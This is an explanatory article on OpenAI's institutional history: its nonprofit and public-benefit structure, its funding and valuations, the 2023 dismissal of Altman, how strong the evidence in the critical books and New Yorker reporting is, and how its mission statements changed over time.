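# OpenAI's institutional history and its critics: mission, governance and relations with government

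## OpenAI's history and legal structure in outline

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It is one of a handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation and still formally controls the business. Investors valued the business at about $1.25 trillion in November 2026.

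Most disputes about OpenAI stem from this pairing of a charity with a very large company. Critics argue that the business has broken the charity's promises and that OpenAI's leaders misled colleagues and officials. OpenAI rejects much of this. The arguments are hard to follow without knowing the order of events and a little American charity law.

### The people

Sam Altman, who earlier ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, co-founded OpenAI and has been its chief executive since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI with Altman at first, provided a large part of its early funding and left in 2018. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, was previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, was OpenAI's first research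 director and later its chief scientist. As a board member he voted to dismiss Altman, and he left the company in 2024.

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and, according to his website, led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Mira Murati was chief technology officer in 2023 and stood in as chief executive for the first weekend after Altman's dismissal. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, joined the nonprofit's board in 2021 and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman. Satya Nadella is the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's first big corporate investor.

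### 2015 to 2020: a charity in need of billions

On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company" with no need to generate a financial return. Its backers, including Musk, Altman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud division, had committed $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

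The nonprofit received far less than that. In the post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) put the total at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk's lawyers have put his gifts at about $38 million. According to OpenAI's post, Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them by email to announce a billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not provide.

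In early 2017 the founders concluded that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power, costing billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a charity could raise. That autumn and winter they and Musk discussed setting up a for-profit company. OpenAI's account of those talks dates from March 2024, after Musk had sued, and so gives one side of a legal dispute. According to that account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, withheld funding while the talks went on, and then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The others refused. In February 2018 OpenAI (2018) publicly told its supporters that Musk was leaving the board because Tesla was turning to AI, which could create a conflict of interest for him, and that he would go on donating and advising. The two explanations are compatible, but OpenAI mentioned a struggle over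 control only in the later one.

OpenAI set up its for-profit company a year later, without Musk. The post *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced it on 11 March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors' returns were capped, with a limit of 100 times their investment in the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit. The company had around 100 employees and sold no products.

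In July, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider, the company whose data centres OpenAI would rent. In return, OpenAI would license its technology to Microsoft, according to KTVU's *Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI* (2019).

In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, then the most powerful language model. Soon afterwards it released its first commercial product, a service that let other firms' software use OpenAI's models. On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure. Several colleagues left around the same time, and in 2021 they and Amodei founded Anthropic.

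### What a nonprofit may do, and who can call it to account

An American nonprofit can sell goods and services, run a surplus, pay good salaries and own companies. But it has no owners to receive the surplus, and it must spend its money on the purpose stated in its founding documents. OpenAI's nonprofit is also a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, so it pays no tax on most of its income, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. To keep this status, it may give insiders reasonable pay for their work but no share of the earnings. It may not support candidates for public office, and it may lobby only to a limited extent. It must get a fair price when it sells something valuable, and if it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable use.

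A company owned by a charity is a separate legal person that can have outside investors and pay them profits. This made the 2019 arrangement possible.

The board of directors has final legal authority over any corporation, charitable or commercial. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest transactions and oversee the managers who run the daily business. The law requires directors to inform themselves properly and to put the organisation's interests before their own. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors chose their own colleagues and successors. The board had four members after Musk left, eight in March 2019 and six by November 2023.

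Those directors owed their loyalty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. OpenAI made this explicit in 2019 by requiring every investor and employee of the capped-profit company to sign a statement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's 2018 statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

If OpenAI's directors neglect its mission, members of the public cannot sue merely because the charity is meant to benefit humanity. American law leaves enforcement chiefly to state attorneys general, the states' senior legal officers, who can investigate a charity, take its directors to court and ask a judge to block a transaction. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California. The federal tax service can also withdraw a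 charity's tax exemption. Donors usually cannot sue merely because they dislike how their money was used, but courts make exceptions, for instance where a donor gave on specific terms. Musk relied on an argument of that kind in the lawsuit he filed in 2024 and lost in May 2026.

### 2022 to 2025: ChatGPT, a dismissal and a new structure

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year its revenue had reached $1 billion. Microsoft committed a further $10 billion in January 2023.

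On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his leadership. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Nadella offered both men jobs at Microsoft, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, under a reshaped board that no longer included Toner or Sutskever.

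In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, attributing the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, announced the final version on 28 October 2025 in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). In this recapitalisation, ordinary shares replaced the capped returns, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. At closing, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the company regardless of the size of its holding, because special voting rights allow it alone to appoint the directors and to replace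 them at any time.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that must name a public benefit in its founding documents. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others materially affected by the company's conduct. A PBC can pay dividends, sell shares and list on a stock exchange like any other for-profit company. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, added the form to its law in 2013. Anthropic is also a PBC.

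OpenAI describes the duty in stronger terms, as a requirement to advance the mission. Delaware's statute describes it as balancing and gives directors wide discretion over the weights. Courts will generally accept the directors' balance if they were informed and had no personal interest in the outcome. The company has to report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares. An attorney general's powers over charities extend to the Foundation because it is a charity, but PBC status alone does not make a company one.

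### The change of scale and the planned stock listing

A private company's valuation is the price per share in its latest deal multiplied by the number of shares. It is based on what some investors paid for a small part of the company, not on an offer for the whole. OpenAI's valuations are given below.

| Date | Valuation | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $86 billion | Sale of employees' shares, pending when the board dismissed Altman |
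| October 2024 | $157 billion | Funding round of $6.6 billion |
| April 2025 | $300 billion | Funding round of $40 billion |
| October 2025 | About $500 billion | Recapitalisation (the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion) |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | Funding round of $122 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | First part of a further round |

The $122 billion March round was roughly 900 times the total that donors had given the nonprofit in its early years. OpenAI (2026) reported at the same time that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and that the company was taking in $2 billion a month. The $122 billion was "committed capital", and some of it came with conditions. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon promised $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $30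 billion each, but $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

OpenAI's latest reported valuation, $1.25 trillion, comes from unnamed sources. A person familiar with the matter said the company had closed on $11 billion at that valuation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), published on 7 November. Two investors told Reuters that OpenAI had originally wanted up to $30 billion at $1.5 trillion. CNBC gave the same final valuation but reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion and had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The round was still open on 1 December, with a reduced target of at most $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half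 of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

OpenAI is also preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. On 8 June 2026, it announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had sent a draft registration to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. The company explained that it expected the news to leak, had not decided on timing and might wait, because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026).

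Executives now suggest that OpenAI could list its shares in 2027. *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Brockman answered "I think so" when asked at a conference in November whether the company would be ready to list that year. EconoTimes puts the listing in the first half of the year. The confidential draft keeps OpenAI's accounts out of public view for now, but the regulator's rules require OpenAI to publish the document at least 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors.

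## The main critical accounts and the evidence behind them

The dates, sums and legal forms in OpenAI's history are largely on the public record. Most accusations against its leaders concern private matters, such as what Altman told his directors and why safety researchers left. The public knows about these mainly from five works: three books, a magazine investigation and an online collection of published material. The later works largely agree about Altman, but several relied on the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be.

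### Who wrote them and what they argue

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, published the earliest of these accounts, *Supremacy*, in 2024. She tells Altman's story alongside that of Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. She argues that both men wanted to build AGI for everyone's benefit but ended up strengthening the technology giants that funded their work, Microsoft and Google. The book won the Financial Times's business book prize, but Olson wrote it before most of OpenAI's internal papers became public.

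Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* followed on 20 May 2025. Hao, who had earlier profiled OpenAI for MIT Technology Review, accuses the company of betraying its mission and likens it and its rivals to colonial empires. She also argues that Altman manipulated and lied to colleagues so habitually that the board could not keep him in check. She interviewed more than 260 people, according to Big Think. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that more than 90 of them were current or former OpenAI executives and employees. Hao also used company memos and Slack messages. OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years after her earlier profile. It later invited her to interview staff at its headquarters, then withdrew the invitation.

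Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, came out on the same day as Hao's book. It grew out of a profile that Hagey and Berber Jin wrote for the Wall Street Journal in 2023, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. Hagey conducted more than 200 interviews, including with Altman, his family and his friends, according to W. W. Norton's description of the book. She finds in Altman, at every stage of his career, a gift for persuasion and a habit of saying things that were not true. She traces his dismissal to complaints from two of his executives, Murati and Sutskever. Before publication, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two books, Hagey's and one by the journalist Ashlee Vance. He added, without naming Hao, that some people were "so intent on twisting things".

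Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* in The New Yorker in April 2026. They interviewed more than 100 people with first-hand knowledge of how Altman does business, spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, and read two sets of papers that nobody had published in full. The first set, the Sutskever memos, is about 70 pages of messages, personnel documents and commentary that Sutskever compiled for other directors in autumn 2023. The second, more than 200 pages, includes the Amodei notes, Dario Amodei's private record of his years at OpenAI. Most interviewees thought Altman had an exceptional will to power and could not be trusted. But Farrow and Marantz write that neither set of papers contains a "smoking gun". The papers describe many alleged deceptions, most of which would look minor on their own.

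Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, launched the website *The OpenAI Files* (2025) on 18 June 2025, four months before OpenAI's recapitalisation. They argue that OpenAI was giving up a legal obligation to humanity in exchange for unlimited returns to investors, and that its leaders had not met the standard of integrity the work demands. The site runs to more than 50 pages, according to The Verge's *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025). Tyler Johnston, who heads the Midas Project, told The Verge that it was an "archival project" and that readers should draw their own conclusions. But in the Tech Oversight Project's launch-day press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the group's director, Sacha Haworth, said the research showed that Altman had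 "repeatedly lied to board members". The release also called for OpenAI to keep its profit caps. Both groups were campaigning while they compiled the site, which may have influenced what they included.

Two books of 2026 cover the wider industry. Kevin Roose, a former New York Times technology columnist, published *The AGI Chronicles* on 6 October. He drew on unpublished company documents and more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Porchlight Books' *The Agi Chronicles* (2026). In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, he said he had wanted to supply a missing "neutral accounting". In *Obsolete*, by contrast, Garrison Lovely argues that people should stop the race to replace human labour. He sits on the board of a campaign group, Irreplaceable, and is giving it his share of the royalties. His book is based on hundreds of conversations with researchers,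 advocates and industry insiders, including the former OpenAI director Helen Toner.

### Five kinds of evidence

The critical accounts draw on five kinds of evidence of very uneven strength. From strongest to weakest, these are sworn testimony, documents from the time, recollections from named sources, recollections from anonymous sources, and compilations.

Sworn testimony carries the most weight because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can press the witness for details. Much of it comes from depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses before a trial. Farrow and Marantz quote from the depositions of Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to dismiss Altman. Witnesses under oath may still be repeating what others told them, however. If Sutskever swears that Murati told him something about Altman, his testimony is good evidence that she said it but much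 weaker evidence that it is true.

Documents written at the time are free of hindsight, but they can conflict, as they do over the board's vote on the capped-profit company. Holden Karnofsky, then a director, objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time show him voting against it, but the official minutes show him abstaining. Farrow and Marantz report that the board's lawyer had warned that Karnofsky's dissent might invite an investigation, and that someone then changed the record, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining.

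Both of The New Yorker's main sets of papers mix documents with argument. Sutskever assembled his memos with like-minded colleagues, at the request of other directors who were deciding whether to keep Altman. The screenshots in the memos are records from the time, but Sutskever's explanations of what they prove are accusations. Amodei kept notes for years but wrote some of them after the events. He wrote that a fundraising idea Altman presented in January 2018 was "in retrospect" one of many warnings he should have taken more seriously, which is a later judgement even though it appears in a file of early notes.

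Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser from 2017, spoke on the record to The New Yorker. Memory is less reliable than a document, but a named witness risks their reputation, and readers can check where they now work.

Anonymous witnesses are harder to assess. The harshest judgement in the article, that Altman is "unconstrained by truth", comes from a board member whom Farrow and Marantz do not name. Readers cannot know whether the same person also helped Hagey or Hao. Insiders will often speak only anonymously, and a careful reporter can check what they say, but readers have to trust that checking. Roose relies heavily on anonymous sources. In *About*, the page introducing his newsletter, he told potential sources that by default he would not attribute any of their conversations.

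Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, observed that news organisations had already published much of the watchdogs' material. Because the site is a compilation, each claim on it is only as strong as the court filing, news story or social media post it came from.

The New Yorker's article ranks highest on this scale. Farrow and Marantz had depositions and internal papers, and they printed replies from the people they accused, though the most damning remarks about Altman's character come from anonymous sources. Hao and Hagey come next. Both had documents but relied more on interviews, and for the boardroom chapters they relied on people with much to lose. Hagey also has Altman on the record. Olson's book matters less for the disputes over Altman's conduct because she wrote it too early to use the internal papers. Roose had unpublished documents,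 but under his terms most of his interviews were anonymous. *The OpenAI Files* ranks last as evidence but is probably the most convenient place to find earlier sources.

Explanations of the dismissal have also changed as better evidence has emerged. In the week it happened, Hao and the journalist Charlie Warzel described it in The Atlantic as a clash between commercial speed and caution about safety. The software developer Simon Willison recommended their article at the time in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* and thought it strongly supported that theory. By 2025 Hao and Hagey both put the directors' distrust of Altman at the centre of their accounts. The two explanations overlap, since some of his alleged untruths concerned safety checks, but they lead to different conclusions. If the directors mainly objected to the pace of product releases, they were enforcing one reading of the mission,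 whereas a chief executive they could not believe would have been a problem for any board.

### Where several accounts share one source

Sutskever's most famous remark about Altman has appeared in several publications, but they may all depend on one witness. Hao reported in The Atlantic in May 2025 that Sutskever did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". A month later the watchdogs put the quotation on their website, crediting The Atlantic, and Nolan repeated it in Fortune, crediting Hao. Farrow and Marantz later printed it in slightly different words, as something Sutskever had said to another board member. They may have had their own source, but that source could have been the same person who spoke to Hao.

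The accounts of the dismissal overlap even more. Hagey reports that some of the directors' most detailed evidence came from Murati and that they felt unable to reveal this. Murati also supplied material for Sutskever's memos, which Farrow and Marantz used a year later. Transformer's *Book Review*, a joint review of Hagey's and Hao's books, says that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey. This makes the reporting more credible, because two journalists, one with Altman's cooperation and one without, heard the same story, but it does not show that they relied on separate groups of witnesses.

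Toner is the source of another allegation that appears in more than one account. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Farrow and Marantz identify two features that lacked approval, one that let users adapt the model to particular tasks and another that deployed it as a personal assistant. The numbers are consistent, but both accounts depend on what Toner learned when she asked for the paperwork. The paperwork itself would be better evidence, but Farrow and Marantz do not quote it.

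*Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, a Vietnamese-language article in Znews, relays Roose's account of Amodei telling colleagues in 2020 that OpenAI had considered selling AGI to governments and had misrepresented its talks with Microsoft. Both complaints also appear in The New Yorker. Farrow and Marantz had other named witnesses and documents from the time for the idea of selling to governments, but their account of the Microsoft talks relies much more on Amodei.

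The best independent support for the complaints about Altman's honesty comes from before OpenAI existed. Senior staff at Loopt, his first company, twice asked its board to replace him, partly because they thought he said things that were untrue. They had no stake in later arguments about AI safety, and most had presumably never met Murati or Toner. Hagey found this episode, and Farrow and Marantz credit her and add their own interviews. A Loopt board member, however, denied that the attempts to remove Altman were serious. Complaints from an earlier job cannot establish what he told OpenAI's directors in 2022 or 2023, but they make it harder to explain all the criticism as a quarrel inside one company.

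### What the witnesses stand to gain

Nearly everyone with inside knowledge of OpenAI has money or a reputation at stake. Musk founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023, the year before his lawsuit. Amodei's Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and investors. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, and Jack Clark, its former policy director, moved to Anthropic. Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law. Sutskever and Murati have each started an AI company. All of these people could benefit if customers and investors trusted Altman less.

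Commercial rivalry does not explain everything they say. Amodei was recording complaints while he was still a senior OpenAI employee, before Anthropic existed, so he cannot have begun his notes to help a competitor. Rivalry is a reason to doubt the notes he wrote after he left, but not an entry from 2019. He did have another motive at that time, since he was in conflict with OpenAI's leaders over how to run the organisation. Some of Altman's defenders describe Amodei and Sutskever as failed contenders for Altman's job.

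Toner and McCauley have to defend the most important decision they made as directors, because if Altman was candid, they nearly destroyed OpenAI without good reason. Murati's position is more awkward because she gave the directors evidence against Altman and later signed the employees' letter demanding his return. She told The New Yorker of her complaints, "Everything I shared was accurate, and I stand behind all of it." She was running her own company by then, but she had made the complaints while she was one of Altman's most senior executives.

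The people who supported Altman had interests too. A share sale pending when he was dismissed would have let many employees cash out millions of dollars. The buyer, the investment firm Thrive, suspended the sale and suggested that it would go ahead only if he came back. Colleagues pleaded by phone with some employees who hesitated to sign the letter supporting him. The letter is therefore good evidence that employees wanted him back, but not that they thought him honest. The investors Ron Conway and Reid Hoffman, whom The New Yorker quotes on the affair, had their own reasons to want the company to survive.

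Criticism from former OpenAI employees is often better evidence than their silence. Many own shares, so a scandal can cost them money. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, according to a Vox report that the watchdogs reproduce. Silence from that period is therefore weak evidence of what former employees thought.

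The rivalry has also produced unreliable material about Altman. Farrow and Marantz found that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, were circulating dozens of pages of opposition research on Altman, including his associates' private contact details and signs of extensive surveillance. People at rival companies and investment firms also hinted to the two reporters that Altman had committed sexual offences against minors. After months of investigation and dozens of interviews, the reporters found no evidence for the rumour. Altman denies it and blames competitors. The episode also helps in judging the rest of the article, because it shows that the reporters rejected a damaging story that interested parties wanted them to print.

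Some journalists and publishers also have ties to AI companies or their critics. The New Yorker disclosed that its owner, Condé Nast, has a content agreement with OpenAI and that Farrow and Marantz are parties to a class action against Anthropic. Critics of AI have funded fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Supporters of faster AI development suspect that the money biases coverage. People familiar with the programme at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Semafor that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. Most fellows are early in their careers, unlike Hao, Hagey, Farrow and Marantz.

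### Reception, and what access to the company is worth

Reviewers agreed more about Altman than about the books. Transformer's reviewer preferred Hagey's book, finding its narrative tighter and better at explaining Altman's rise. He admired Hao's reporting but thought her polemics against the AI industry weakened it, and he found her comparisons with slavery and colonialism distasteful. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* called both books excellent. It agreed that Hao went too far in comparing AI companies to empires, but found her concerns about Altman valid on the evidence of both books. Deck, writing in The Nation, found the comparison compelling and regretted only that boardroom drama so often pushed it into the background.

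The reviews also show the benefits and drawbacks of access. Hagey could question Altman about his childhood, his companies and his dismissal. According to The Economist, she explains away some of his behaviour as a dislike of conflict and ordinary Silicon Valley haste. Transformer's reviewer complained that she sometimes let Altman have the last word, especially on the agreements that silenced former staff, where he thought Hao had done better. Hao did not have to keep anyone at the company happy, but she had less chance to hear its side.

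Alex Heath's TIME article *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026) relied on extensive interviews in which OpenAI's leaders set out their plans. Such articles are the best source for what executives are willing to say under their own names. Altman told TIME, "We clearly had some missteps as a company", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). Few of the critical accounts can offer an on-the-record admission like this. However, Altman was referring to the company's recent troubles before its planned stock listing, and his remark does not confirm what former directors say about 2023.

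The New Yorker's article was critical of Altman even though he cooperated with it. The blog Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) praised the article as "meticulously researched and sourced" and credited Altman for granting so many interviews. His answers appear throughout the article, often as denials or statements that he does not remember. Readers can weigh these answers against the accusations, though his not remembering an event rarely settles which side is right.

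### One allegation traced to its source

Altman's critics say that in 2023 he falsely told Murati that a new product did not need a safety review.

Farrow and Marantz give the fullest version in The New Yorker, which they took from Sutskever's memos. As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo, Altman "apparently" told Murati that the model did not need safety approval and cited the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon. Murati asked Kwon about this on Slack, and he answered, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression." An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal".

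Hagey had told what is evidently the same story a year earlier. According to the summary in Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, Altman claimed that a company lawyer had said a ChatGPT product needed no safety review, but the lawyer then told Murati he had never said so. Hagey's evidence was a Slack screenshot that Murati had given the board. Murati also supplied material for Sutskever's memos, so the two accounts almost certainly come from her and from one exchange of messages, and they count as one source.

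The evidence is good for part of the claim. Kwon, a lawyer who still works for OpenAI, wrote his reply at the time and had no obvious reason to embarrass Altman. The company's response, as Farrow and Marantz print it, plays down the exchange but doesn't deny it. What Altman said to Murati is less certain. Futurism reports that his claim appears in the screenshot, which would mean it was also in writing, but the word "apparently" in The New Yorker leaves room for doubt. If he said it aloud, the evidence is Murati's account, which she has since defended publicly.

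Kwon's words are also milder than Futurism's paraphrase. He wrote that he was confused about how Altman had got that impression, which Altman could have formed by misunderstanding a lawyer. Neither version shows that Altman knew the statement was false, or that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. The evidence strongly supports the claim that Altman gave Murati wrong information about a safety requirement, but calling it a lie requires inferring his intent from other episodes, as Sutskever did.

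## Mission: what OpenAI promised and what became of it

The case against OpenAI as an institution relies more on published promises, which anyone can compare with what followed, whereas much of the case against Altman relies on private conversations. OpenAI promised to benefit humanity, to be open, to put safety before speed, and not to race other developers to AGI. It made these four promises in documents of very different legal force, though critics often speak of them as a single broken mission.

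A nonprofit's certificate of incorporation legally binds its directors, whereas the OpenAI Charter is a page on the company's website and binds nobody by itself. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, pointed out during the restructuring that the Charter had contractual force from 2019 only because the capped-profit company's operating agreement gave it priority over profit. A blog post normally creates no legal duty, though a court may treat it as evidence of what an organisation told its donors. Private assurances are weaker still, because people can later disagree about whether anyone gave them.

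### To benefit humanity

OpenAI's founders filed the nonprofit's certificate on 8 December 2015, three days before they announced the organisation. A copy is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), sent to California's registry of charities. The nonprofit's stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public". It was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property was irrevocably dedicated to these purposes. The certificate did not mention AGI.

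The current wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which states that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The certificate as amended on 23 April 2020 states the same purpose, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025).

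Charities also describe their mission every year in a public tax return, which the IRS can use to judge whether they should keep their tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, extracted OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024, which include six different versions.

| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI aims to develop digital intelligence in whichever way will probably do most good for "humanity as a whole", and describes itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" and "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". |
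| 2018 and 2019 | OpenAI drops the sentence about sharing its plans and capabilities. |
| 2020 | OpenAI drops "as a whole". |
| 2021 | OpenAI's mission is now to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity, and its goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself. |
| 2022 and 2023 | OpenAI adds a word, so that its AI "safely benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | OpenAI cuts the whole statement to one sentence: its mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". |

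The last version of the mission statement, for 2024, became public in November 2025, a month after the recapitalisation, and critics focused on the missing word "safely". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the word had been in every earlier filing, but its own list of the statements shows the word only in 2022 and 2023. The broader complaint is still correct, because every statement before 2024 mentioned safe AI in some form and the 2024 statement does not. OpenAI also deleted "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase it had kept in its filings for years after setting up a company to earn money for investors.

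OpenAI replies that its mission never changed. In May 2025 it announced that "our mission remains the same" and that the new company would share it. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) described the restructuring as part of nearly a decade of evolution to further that mission. In its fullest answer, which Gioino quotes, OpenAI said that it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by building safe AGI and sharing the benefits, and that the words and approach "changed to serve the same goal".

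OpenAI is legally right about 2025. The certificate already had the shorter purpose by April 2020, so the edit to the tax return did not change the directors' duty. In October 2025 OpenAI accepted conditions from California's attorney general in return for his not opposing the recapitalisation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit keeps the mission in its certificate and the new company's mission must be identical. OpenAI's claim is less convincing for the whole period since 2015. The founders' certificate had a different purpose, and the two share only the aim of benefiting the public, which is so general that almost any product could qualify.

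Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, argued that if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. Two facts weaken his objection. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. And under the MoU, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this the most important concession the attorneys general won. Directors must still interpret the mission as including safety, though its text doesn't mention it.

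### To be open

In its founding post, OpenAI said that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and that its patents "will be shared with the world". The certificate was more guarded, stating that the nonprofit would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left the directors to decide when this applied.

OpenAI began to retreat early, dropping open sharing from its tax statement for 2018 and warning in that year's Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing in the future". Anyone who joined or gave money after that had fair notice. In 2019 it delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was unsure of the effects on society. Altman (2026) calls that concern "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles*. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model,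 and in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing safety and also competition, which the Charter had not given as a reason for publishing less. OpenAI released two models for anyone to download in August 2025, but it keeps its most capable ones closed.

There is a respectable case for secrecy, since careless and hostile developers can also use published methods. The founders allowed for this in their founding post, where they hoped AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the post on the day it appeared, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely". It is unclear when or why the company cut that word, which gave it its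 best justification for publishing less.

### To put safety before speed

OpenAI never explicitly promised to put safety before speed. In its founding post, it hoped to become an institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". In the Charter, it committed to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and worried about a race that left no time for precautions. Altman also gave some people private assurances. According to the Amodei notes, he wanted a lab that would focus on safety, "maybe not right away, but as soon as it can be".

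OpenAI made its most specific promise in mid-2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date", computing power potentially worth more than $1 billion. The team was to find ways to make AI systems act as people intend, even when those systems are far more capable than people. OpenAI warned that without a solution, AGI might lead to human disempowerment or extinction. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and Leike later told Farrow and Marantz that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool".

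Altman had already used a similar idea in recruiting. In late 2022 he wrote to a Berkeley doctoral student that he was thinking of committing $1 billion to alignment, perhaps as a prize for researchers anywhere in the world. The student took leave to join OpenAI. By spring 2023 Altman had stopped mentioning the prize and was arguing for an in-house team instead.

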